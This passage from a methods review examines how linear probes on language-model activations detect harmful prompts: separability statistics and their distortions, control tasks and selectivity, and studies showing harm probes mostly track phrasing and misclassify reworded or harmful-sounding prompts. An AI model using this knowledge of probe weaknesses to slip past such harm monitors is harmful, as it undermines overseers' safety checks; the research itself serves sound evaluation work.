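where S₁ and S₀ are the average distances of the examples from their own class mean. Lower is better. Points in the example lie about √4,096 = 64 from their mean, so the index is 128/4 = 32, which looks terrible. For two classes of equal spread in many dimensions, both statistics follow from the trace-based ratio R: the silhouette is about 1 − 1/√(1 + R) and the index about √(2/R). A paper that reports all three has therefore reported little more than one result.

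Published values come close to this relation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on completing facts about people, such as the name of someone's father. It sorted the wrong answers by whether the model had drawn on what it had learned about the person. In Llama, wrong answers that had not drawn on this knowledge were well separated from correct answers, with an index of 0.932 and a silhouette of 0.397. The relation gives a silhouette of 0.45 for that index.

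Wrong answers that did draw on such knowledge had a silhouette of 0.002 and an index of 14.22 against correct answers, which Cheang and colleagues read as strong overlap. Yet a probe on the last token separated the same two categories with an AUROC of 0.69, which is weak but well above chance. The AUROC for the other kind of wrong answer was 0.93. Comparing the probe with the cluster statistics is loose, because the probe read the final layer and the plots that the statistics were meant to confirm show layer 25. Still, the result is consistent with the arithmetic, since a silhouette near zero in thousands of dimensions does not rule out a direction that a probe can use.

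A silhouette can also overstate how linearly separable two classes are. Suppose the classes have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and the other has 2. In high dimensions, members of the tight class are much closer to each other than to the other class and have silhouettes of about 0.37. Members of the loose class have silhouettes of about −0.21, so the average is 0.08. That is eighty times the value for the two clouds above, even though the AUROC is 0.5 along every direction. The difference in spread is real, but a linear probe can't use it to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

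Class overlap is the share of examples that lie closer to the mean of the other class than to their own. It equals the error rate of the difference-in-means classifier with its boundary at the midpoint between the means. In the example it is 2.3%. As an error rate, it doesn't measure the width of the gap, but it is easy to interpret and doesn't shrink or grow with the number of dimensions.

Sahoo and colleagues report a Fisher ratio of 4.23, an overlap of 12.3% and a silhouette of 0.245 for toxic and non-toxic comments in a Qwen base model with 0.6 billion parameters and 896-dimensional activations. If the two clusters were round, a Fisher ratio of 4.23 would imply an overlap of 7%, which is reasonably close to the reported value because real clusters aren't round. But it would also imply a silhouette of about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the reported value. Unless toxic comments are spread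 much more or much less widely than other comments, either the Fisher ratio or the silhouette must have been calculated with a different formula from the one given. Sahoo and colleagues also found lower separability in an instruction-tuned model, but that model has 4 billion parameters, so size could explain the difference.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are enough to keep the classes apart. For two classes, Bhattarai and Alhanai define it as

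α = 2/N_crit

where N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the examples is linearly separable with high probability. To project 4,096 numbers onto 100 dimensions at random, a researcher replaces them with 100 random combinations. For a finite set of examples, the share of projections that are separable rises gradually with the number of dimensions, and *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) takes the inflection point of that curve as the critical dimension.

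The idea extends Cover's separating capacity from single points to whole classes. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) predicts this capacity from three properties: the radius of each class relative to the length of its mean vector, the number of dimensions the class occupies, and the correlation between the class centres. Capacity rises as these decrease. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) illustrates the effects of the first two with pairs of synthetic Gaussian clouds, each with 200 points in a 1,000-dimensional space. Capacity fell as the clouds grew from 2 to 10 dimensions and as their radius grew from 0.8 to 2.

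*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), which developed the theory of manifold capacity, defines radius and dimension from "anchor points", the parts of each class that hold the maximum-margin plane in place. They therefore differ from the ordinary radius and dimension of a cloud of points. Capacity depends on the edges of the classes that face each other, as the support-vector margin does, while d′ and the ratios depend on the average example.

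### How a few hundred examples distort the statistics

So far we have assumed that the class means are known exactly. A researcher has to estimate them, and in thousands of dimensions the estimation error changes the results drastically. Suppose there are 225 examples from each cloud, about as many as in XSTest.

1. Each estimated mean is off by random noise with a variance of 1/225 in every dimension. The difference between the two means has noise with a variance of 2/225 in every dimension. Over 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of this noise is 4,096 × 2/225 = 36.4.
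2. In so many dimensions the noise is almost at right angles to the true difference, which has a squared length of 16. The estimated difference therefore has a squared length of about 16 + 36.4 = 52.4, and a length of 7.24.
3. On the training examples, the class means lie exactly 7.24 apart along the estimated direction. The spread within each class is still 1, so d′ is 7.2.
4. New examples come from clouds whose means are 4 apart along the true direction. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is 4/7.24 = 0.55, an angle of about 56 degrees. Along the estimated direction, the means of new examples lie 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 apart, so d′ is 2.2.

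The d′ measured on the training data is higher than the true value of 4, while the probe achieves only about half the true value on new prompts. Its accuracy on new prompts is 86.5%, rather than the 97.7% expected from a d′ of 4. With 2,000 examples per class, d′ would be 4.5 on the training data and 3.6 on new prompts.

Fan and Fan (2008) derived the general result in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, for problems such as diagnosing tumours from thousands of gene measurements. They studied the difference-in-means classifier with each coordinate standardised, and their bound on its error gives the same 13.5% for these clouds. They also proved that noise in the estimated means can reduce this classifier to guessing even when the classes are perfectly separable. For gene data, they suggested keeping only the coordinates with a large difference between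 classes. That would help a harm probe only if the harm signal is concentrated in a few coordinates of the residual stream.

The other statistics are affected to varying degrees. The last column of the table gives their values when both samples come from the same cloud, so there is no true separation between them.

| Statistic | The two clouds themselves | 225 examples from each cloud | Two samples of 225 from one cloud |
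|---|---|---|---|
| d′ along the difference in means | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Trace-based ratio | 0.0020 | 0.0064 | 0.0044 |
| Ratio with mean variance | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | 32 | 18 | 21 |
| Class overlap | 2.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Support-vector gap | none | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Critical dimension N_crit | none | about 200 | 224 |
| Silhouette | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

A sample can show a wide support-vector gap even when the classes overlap. No plane separates the two clouds here, yet 450 examples drawn from them leave a gap of 6.8. Most of that gap is unrelated to the classes, since two samples from a single cloud leave a gap of 5.7. For N examples from one cloud, the gap is about 2√((d − N)/N) standard deviations, where d is the width of the model, so it grows with width and shrinks as the sample grows. The critical dimension also depends little on the difference between the classes.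 Cover's formula gives 224 for 450 points from one cloud. Projecting the two clouds onto that many dimensions reduces the distance between their means from 4 to less than 1, so the real difference barely lowers the critical dimension. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* reports a similar floor in practice, with random-weight networks having capacities close to the theoretical lower bound.

The silhouette is the only statistic in the table unaffected by noise in the estimated means, because it compares individual examples. The trace-based ratio is easy to correct. With n independent examples per class, the noise adds 1/n to it on average, whatever the covariance. Subtracting 1/225 = 0.0044 from 0.0064 recovers the true value of 0.0020. For d′ and class overlap, it is best to estimate the means on one set of prompts and score another. Braun and colleagues estimated their means from 250 training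 samples per dataset, so a d′ computed on those same samples would be somewhat inflated.

Real activations distort the statistics less than round clouds do, because most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. For two samples from one distribution, d′ on the training data is about √(2k/n), where k = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) is the effective number of dimensions. Round clouds have a k of 4,096, which gives a spurious d′ of 6.0. If k were 100, it would be 0.9. A researcher can measure the spurious d′ directly by shuffling the labels and recomputing d′.

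### Scale and very large coordinates

Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the support-vector margin ten times as wide and leaves the other statistics unchanged, so raw margins can't be compared across models. According to Sadeghi and Becker's figures, activations in their Gemma model have typical standard deviations more than 600 times those in their Llama model. Margins would differ by about the same factor even if both models separated the data equally well. Dividing the margin by the average distance of the examples from their mean removes this dependence on scale.

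Uneven scales within one model are harder to deal with. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates in the example has a standard deviation of 100 and does not differ between the classes. The true direction still has a d′ of 4, but the trace-based ratio drops from 0.0020 to 0.0006 because this coordinate contributes more variance than all the others together.

The estimated difference in means separates the classes much worse. With 225 examples per class, noise alone typically separates the two sample means by 100 × √(2/225) = 9.4 on the large coordinate. The score w · h multiplies that coordinate by 9.4, so the score fluctuates by about 943 from prompt to prompt, while the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts differ by only 16. As a result, d′ on new data falls from 2.2 to 0.02, but standardising each coordinate restores it to 2.2.

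Tsatsos compared the difference-in-means direction of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that of a model distilled from it, repeating the comparison with each group of XSTest prompts left out in turn. On raw activations, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group was left out. Tsatsos attributes this variation to a few coordinates with very large values. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the average cosine was 0.82 and hardly varied.

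Standardising affects the result because it gives a nearly constant coordinate the same weight as one that carries a lot of information. Scaling each activation to length 1, as Sahoo and colleagues did, discards any difference in length between the classes. In Cheang and colleagues' Llama model, for example, the activations for people the model had little information on were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. A silhouette or a trace-based ratio can't be reproduced without a description of the scaling.

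### Entanglement between features

All of these statistics compare two classes of text. The alignment hypothesis of Li and colleagues also depends on how much the toxicity direction overlaps with those of other concepts, which they call entanglement. If v_i is the unit vector for feature i, its entanglement is

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

which is the largest absolute cosine between it and any other feature. The absolute value matters because a direction that points exactly the opposite way overlaps completely: adding one feature removes the other.

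Two features can be strongly entangled and still easy to read. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example have an entanglement of 0.6, yet the readout direction (1, −0.75) gives them scores of 1 and 0. If the activations also have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the score has a standard deviation of 0.125, so d′ for "cat" is 8 and a probe would be almost perfect. But adding the "cat" vector to an activation also moves it by 0.6 along the "happy" vector, so steering one concept disturbs the other. Conversely, a direction at right angles to every other feature has an entanglement of 0, but a probe would still do badly if there were enough noise along it.

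When a network has more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. The Welch bound states that among N unit vectors in M dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute cosine of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

or more. Equality requires every pair to overlap equally.

Li and colleagues tested how entanglement depends on the training data in a 4-layer transformer with a 4-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which are simple rules for which of four symbols follows which. Each chain generates four distinct sequences, each counted as one feature, so the network had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. The Welch bound is √(8/44) = 0.43. The network could not have reached this floor, because that would require all 12 feature directions to meet at the same angle, and at most six lines in four dimensions can do so.

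The experiment made one chain rarer than the others and varied how much data it contributed. Ten networks with different random seeds were trained on each mixture. The feature directions came from the weights of linear probes. Features from the well-represented chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the bound. Features from the rare chain started out more entangled, but this fell sharply as their data increased, approaching the average of the others. This supports the idea that rare features get less dedicated space in a network. It doesn't show that extra data would bring a feature below the average, and 12 artificial sequences in 4 dimensions are a much simpler case than toxicity in a language model.

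A second synthetic experiment suggests that separation statistics can't be used to measure entanglement. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one target feature and many background features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Across 6,000 runs, they varied the distance between the classes, the number of active background features and the largest overlap that any two features could have. This largest overlap had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.01 with manifold capacity. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated difference in means matched the true feature direction. Part of that correlation is arithmetic because, as in step 4 above, with a fixed number of examples, a larger distance between the classes relative to their spread always brings the estimated direction closer to the true one.

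In a real model, entanglement is much harder to measure than separation because it requires directions for the other concepts, and nobody has a full list of them. Li and colleagues note that the number of features is hard to estimate outside controlled settings, and they measured probe accuracy instead in their Olmo-1B models. Noise in the estimated directions also makes them look less entangled than they are. If two directions are estimated from separate samples and each has a cosine of 0.55 with its true direction, a true overlap of 0.8 would appear as about 0.24.

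## Control tasks and selectivity

Every score from a trained probe depends partly on what the probe learned from its labels, as well as on what the model learned in pretraining. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, John Hewitt compares this to photography. Training a classifier on a camera's photographs doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images. Activations similarly contain information about the words of a text, so a probe with enough examples can itself learn which words go with which label. Held-out accuracy doesn't rule this out if the same words appear in the test data.

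### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other tags. The activations came from ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. The method has four steps:

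1. For each word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs), draw a tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of that word the random tag, in both the training and the test sentences, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

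ELMo cannot have learned the random tags in pretraining, so the probe has to learn them itself, which it can do if the activations identify the word. On word types that don't occur in the training data, the probe can do no better than chance. The best possible control score is therefore the share of test words whose type occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
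|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the two with 1,000-unit layers also learned over 90% of the random tags. Their 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a single hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as the "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for "name" and "plural", which a linear probe is less able to do.

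Only some forms of regularisation raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but at a rate of 40% it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes. Shrinking the hidden layers to 10 units raised selectivity by more than 11 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. A penalty on large weights and a smaller training set also raised it in some settings. The rank limit in the table isn't useful for a linear harm probe, because it restricts a 45-way classifier to ten combinations of coordinates, and a harmful-or-harmless probe already uses just one. The remaining options are to strengthen the weight penalty, use fewer training prompts or give the probe fewer coordinates.

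Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and its second 96.6%, so earlier work had credited the first with the better representation of parts of speech. But control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so the second is more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the word vectors, and its probe may have scored higher because it could identify words more easily. Hewitt cautions that this only reopens the question of which layer is better. A harm probe that scores highest in an early layer could likewise turn out to be more selective in a later one.

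### Random labels for whole prompts

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. The control fails if the inputs are whole prompts and each is labelled by a coin toss, which is the obvious way to follow that description. Unlike words, prompts don't normally recur between training and test data, so nothing the probe memorised about the training prompts helps it predict the label of a new one. Expected accuracy on held-out prompts is therefore 50% for every probe, layer and model. Selectivity becomes accuracy minus 50, which ranks probes exactly as accuracy does.

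This failure is easy to miss because chance-level control accuracy looks like a good result. Even a probe that has memorised every random training label scores only 50% on new prompts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences in this way. On a task where chance was 0.500, mean control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, with no pattern across layers.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random letter from A to D, and took a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the score was not an artefact of the probe. But unless questions recur, any probe would score about 25% on those random letters. Always answering A would have been a more demanding baseline, since it scores 37% on the real answers (71 of 191).

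When a probe predicts numerical values, selectivity (the real probe's score minus the control probe's) can be higher than the real probe's score. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed Pythia, a family of base models with published pretraining checkpoints, for statistics such as how often one token follows another. They used different token sequences for training and testing. The control probe did worse than always predicting the average, so its R² was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

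Random labels for whole prompts can still expose a flaw in the scoring. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a nonlinear probe as correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses, but one task, naming an object's colour, had only about eight answers. On this task, a probe on a Llama base model scored 0.824, below the control score of 0.882. The probe only needed to learn the list of colours to score this well.

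Random labels can also show how much choosing the best layer on the test data inflates accuracy. With 200 test prompts, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 32 layers would reach about 57% on random labels if the layers were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on many shuffles of the labels gives the right baseline for the real labels. The spread of those runs matters as well as their average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared random labels with random directions and found that the two controls differed more in spread than in mean.

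### Labels that recur across the split

Belinkov wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences. One answer is to choose a property of the prompt, such as its topic, template, opening verb or last word, and randomly assign a label to each value that occurs in both the training and test sets, so that all prompts sharing that value get the same label.

Wang and colleagues did this for a task in which the probe predicts whether a verb is singular or plural from the part of the sentence before it. No sentence opening appeared in both the training and test sets, but the control label depended only on the opening's last token, which could appear in both. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned control labels by position instead, giving all activations at one position the same random label. Its probes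 predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often at early positions. The control probe also uses the weight penalty chosen for the real one, since otherwise the two scores would describe different probes.

An invented example shows what this adds for harmful prompts. Take 800 prompts that open with 40 different verbs, 20 prompts per verb. Half the verbs lean harmful, with 16 harmful prompts out of 20, and the other half lean harmless, with 4 out of 20. Hold out five prompts per verb in the same proportions, which leaves 600 for training and 200 for testing. A probe that knew only the verb would get 80% of the test prompts right. For the control, give one label to ten of the harmful-leaning and ten of the harmless-leaning verbs, and the other label to the rest, so that the control labels are unrelated to harm.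 Suppose the results are:

| Illustrative numbers | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on harm | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy on random labels per prompt | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on random labels per verb | 96% | 62% |
| Selectivity with labels per prompt | 34 | 34 |
| Selectivity with labels per verb | −12 | 22 |

The two layers look identical when control labels are assigned per prompt, but differ when they are assigned per verb. If the probe either identifies the verb or guesses, a control accuracy of 96% means that it identifies the verb roughly 92% of the time, and 62% means roughly 24%. Identifying the verb that often would give about 78% accuracy on the harm task in the early layer and 57% in the later one. The verb alone could therefore explain most of the early layer's score, but little of the later layer's. The later layer's probe could still be relying on something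 else, such as topic, which would need a separate control.

A second control from the same paper avoids this estimate. It shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, so every position keeps its success rate. In the example, shuffling within each verb would keep the 16-to-4 ratio but randomize which prompts count as harmful. No probe could average above 80% on those labels, so a real score of 84% is at least four points higher than a probe could achieve from the verb alone.

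Such a control is informative only if the probe could detect the chosen attribute in the activations and the attribute occurs in both the training and the test data. If the activations are averages over the last 8 tokens, they reflect the opening verb of a long prompt only indirectly, so the last word may be a better choice. When Tsatsos held out whole groups of XSTest prompts, no prompt type was in both the training and the test data, so random labels for prompt types would again give 50%. A researcher could instead attach the labels to wording that recurs between groups, or run both the real and the control probe on a second split that divides each group between training and test data.

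Selectivity also depends on the number of distinct values. Penn Treebank, the corpus Hewitt and Liang used, has thousands of word types, whereas a prompt set may have ten topics. A linear probe in thousands of dimensions can assign any labels to ten well-separated topics, so control accuracy will be close to 100% and selectivity will be zero or negative even if the model represents harm well. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that a property is missing. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties of sentence structure, because word identity was easier to read than either, yet selectivity still rose steadily during pretraining. With few values, a single draw of random labels can also line up with harm by chance, which is a reason to balance the draw as in the example and to average over several draws.

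### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the model with one of the same architecture whose weights are random. A probe's accuracy on the random model can't come from pretraining. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) applied this control to GPT-2. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 89.6% on the trained model and 38.8% on the untrained one, while always guessing the most common tag scored 12.6%. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the probe scored 81.2% on the trained model and 78.3% on the untrained one, the same as a constant guess. The trained model's score is only 2.9 points above both baselines, so it is a much weaker result than it would seem on its own.

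How to interpret an untrained baseline depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left only the layers above them untrained. A linear probe on this model reached 96.3%, just short of the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. In a fully untrained transformer, each token still has its own random vector, so an average over tokens still depends on which words the prompt contains. If a harm probe does well on such a transformer, word identity is enough to solve much of the dataset.

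Repeated test items can also inflate an untrained network's probe accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that 97% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset occurred in the training data with only one label. After they removed the items that a simple lookup could solve, a linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT, a trained language model, and 24.8% on its untrained counterpart, a much wider gap than on the full test set. Prompt datasets written from templates could have the same problem, so it makes sense to remove near-duplicates before comparing trained and untrained models.

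### Description length and training-set size

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

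L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

where the sum runs over all later examples, and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6.

Suppose we send 400 harm labels in blocks of 50, 50, 100 and 200. The first block takes 50 bits because the probe is still untrained. With layer A, the later blocks take 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 bits per label, bringing the total to 150 bits. With layer B, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, bringing the total to 205. The final probes are equally good, but the probe on layer A learned the distinction from fewer examples.

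Voita and Titov tested the method on real and random word tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy wrongly ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of the ten probe designs they tried on those vectors, while description length never did. On the first layer above the word vectors, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96.

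Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that the method is necessary. In large datasets, ordinary accuracy distinguished trained from untrained networks well enough once they had removed repeated items. They limit their argument to large datasets, so it doesn't settle whether the method is necessary for a few hundred prompts. On small sets, however, a few confident mistakes can dominate the total, and the result depends heavily on the weight penalty.

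Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of training examples is a simpler way to get much the same information. General rules should take fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. Hewitt and Liang found this for parts of speech, where training on less data raised selectivity. For the harder task of linking each word to the word it depends on, less data mainly hurt accuracy on the real task. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data of a part-of-speech probe on Pythia-410M to a sixty-fourth, or about 2,800 words, its typical accuracy fell only from 82% to 72%.

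A slow rise in a learning curve is harder to interpret, because estimation noise alone slows learning in a wide model, as it did for the two clouds in the previous section. It is therefore best to compare learning curves for harm between layers of one model, or between the model and its untrained counterpart.

### The probe or the representation

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan object that control accuracy should then not depend on the model, but in their tests it did. A linear probe correctly predicted 48.8% of their random word tags from trained GPT-2 and 35.8% from the untrained version. They also tested a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. Selectivity and the untrained-network test gave opposite rankings of which method learned more of the task on its own. The prompt method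 had lower selectivity than the linear probe (19.8 against 40.8), which counts against it. But it did better on the untrained-network test because it hardly beat a constant guess when the model was untrained.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the activations, because it would extract everything the sentence determines. Instead of control tasks, they propose control functions, which reduce each activation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They then measure how much information about the label is lost. Zhu and Rudzicz reply in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, in theory and in their experiments.

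Hewitt and Liang treat a score as depending on both the probe and the representation, and the GPT-2 numbers fit that view. Control accuracy measures how easily this probe can identify words, verbs or topics in these activations and attach labels to them. That is useful to know about a layer, but subtracting control accuracy from task accuracy hides it. A selectivity of 30 could come from task and control accuracies of 95% and 65%, or of 70% and 40%, so papers should report both.

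### Features that accompany harm

A control task cannot show whether a probe is detecting harm or another real feature correlated with it. Suppose all the harmful prompts in a dataset are blunt commands from one source and all the harmless ones are polite questions from another. A probe could separate them perfectly by politeness. Politeness would not help it predict random labels, so its selectivity would be high. The probes Tsatsos trained often flag benign prompts that only sound harmful, and no control task would have revealed this.

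*Excess Separability* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing whether a model saw a benchmark during training, where the two sets of items being compared may differ on the surface. It requires two controls, random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences. For harmful content, the surface classifier is a text-only baseline.

Another option is to hold the suspected feature constant. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) to test whether probes detect only what a model needs. They trained models on sentence pairs that all had the same value of some property, such as past tense, so the property could not help with the task. As Belinkov reports, probes could still learn to predict the property. A harm dataset can instead hold features constant to limit what a probe can use. If every prompt comes from one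 source and opens with the same verb, the probe can't use the source or the verb to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it can still use any remaining difference in wording.

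## Telling harmful meaning from harmful-sounding words

Most harm datasets take their harmful prompts from one collection and their harmless ones from another, so the two classes differ in wording as well as in harm. A probe that separates "How to make a bomb" from "Give three tips for staying healthy" may have detected the harm, the word "bomb", or the difference between a prompt that opens with "How" and a command.

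A text-only baseline estimates how well wording alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It learns from the same labelled prompts as the probe, but its input is the text itself, usually as counts of words or short strings of characters. If it scores as high as the probe, the probe's results on that dataset can't show that the activations contain any information beyond vocabulary.

### Near-perfect accuracy that does not carry over

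In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that harm probes rely mainly on surface patterns. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activations in the last layer, mostly in instruction-tuned models. Each training set paired one harmful dataset with one benign dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model and dataset pair.

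They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, a classifier that learns how often each word occurs in each class and combines these frequencies as if the words were independent. Its inputs were counts of single words or of two or three adjacent words (n-grams). It scored 84% to 100%, and more than 95% on most pairs, so these datasets leave a probe almost no room to do better than word counts. The scores are weaker evidence of how the probes work, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every label for different reasons.

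The next test used new datasets. The probes learned from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Wang and colleagues tested them on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and on two harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The results for two of the seven models, restated as the share of prompts that the probe flagged as harmful, were:

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
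|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These results may be less bad than they look because each test set contains only one class. Accuracy on AdvBench is therefore just the share of prompts above a threshold that the probe learned from other data. The fall from 99% to 0.4% means that nearly all AdvBench prompts landed on the harmless side. We would not expect this from a probe with no information, which would be right about half the time on a balanced set. Format may explain much of the fall. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas AdvBench consists of commands, as Alpaca mostly does. A probe that had partly learned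 to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless whatever else it had learned.

Dolly can be used to check how much a misplaced threshold could explain, because the same threshold applies to it. If each AdvBench prompt in the first row of the table is paired with each Dolly prompt, the probe flagged only the harmful prompt in 36% of the pairs, so that prompt must have the higher score. In 8%, it flagged only the harmless one. In the remaining 56%, it flagged both prompts or neither, so either could have the higher score. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.36 to 0.92, and the probe may still have ranked the prompts well.

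In other rows the ranking itself must have failed. Seven models, two training sets and two harmful test sets give 28 comparisons with Dolly, and in 14 of them the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones. This could not happen at any threshold if harmful prompts scored higher across the board. Some of the gaps are small, but in one comparison the probe flagged 0.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

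Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller check on three base models, training probes on BeaverTailsEval and testing them on AdvBench. Accuracy was above 99% on familiar data but 33% to 47% on AdvBench. Probes on the instruction-tuned versions scored 34% to 43% on AdvBench, so post-training neither caused nor fixed the problem. The choice of layer didn't matter much. Even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, probes reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, which is another sign that the data was easy.

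### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these cleaned prompts, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing the requests, and the probes flagged at most 17% of the reworded versions.

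For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench, with Alpaca as the benign training set, the share of prompts flagged was:

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | about 99% | not reported |
| Harmless request | 79% | 4% |

The bottom row shows a large effect of phrasing. The empty cell, for harmful requests in new phrasing, would show whether harm has an effect of its own. If the probe had passed these requests too, phrasing would explain nearly all of the results. If it had still flagged most of them, the probe would be responding to harm as well as phrasing. The left-hand column doesn't settle this, because a flag shows only that a prompt scored above the threshold. Replacing the harmful content could have lowered the scores a lot while leaving most of them above it.

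The rewriting may also have made some cleaned prompts strange text unlike anything in the benign training data, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for words that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The reworded prompts could have passed as benign more easily because, like most of Alpaca, they were written by a language model.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that probes trained on such datasets respond heavily to phrasing. It is weaker evidence that the activations lack a separate direction for harm, because nothing in the training data penalised a probe for using phrasing, and a probe would use it even if such a direction were available. Testing whether the direction exists requires training data that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful.

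The models seemed to do better than the probes. Wang and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models whether each prompt was harmful, and the answers were correct for 96.5% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. The models had been given no labelled examples from these datasets, so they can't have learned to distinguish the sources as a probe can. But the test used the ordinary prompts, not the cleaned ones, so a model that answered "Yes" to any alarming word would also have scored well. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

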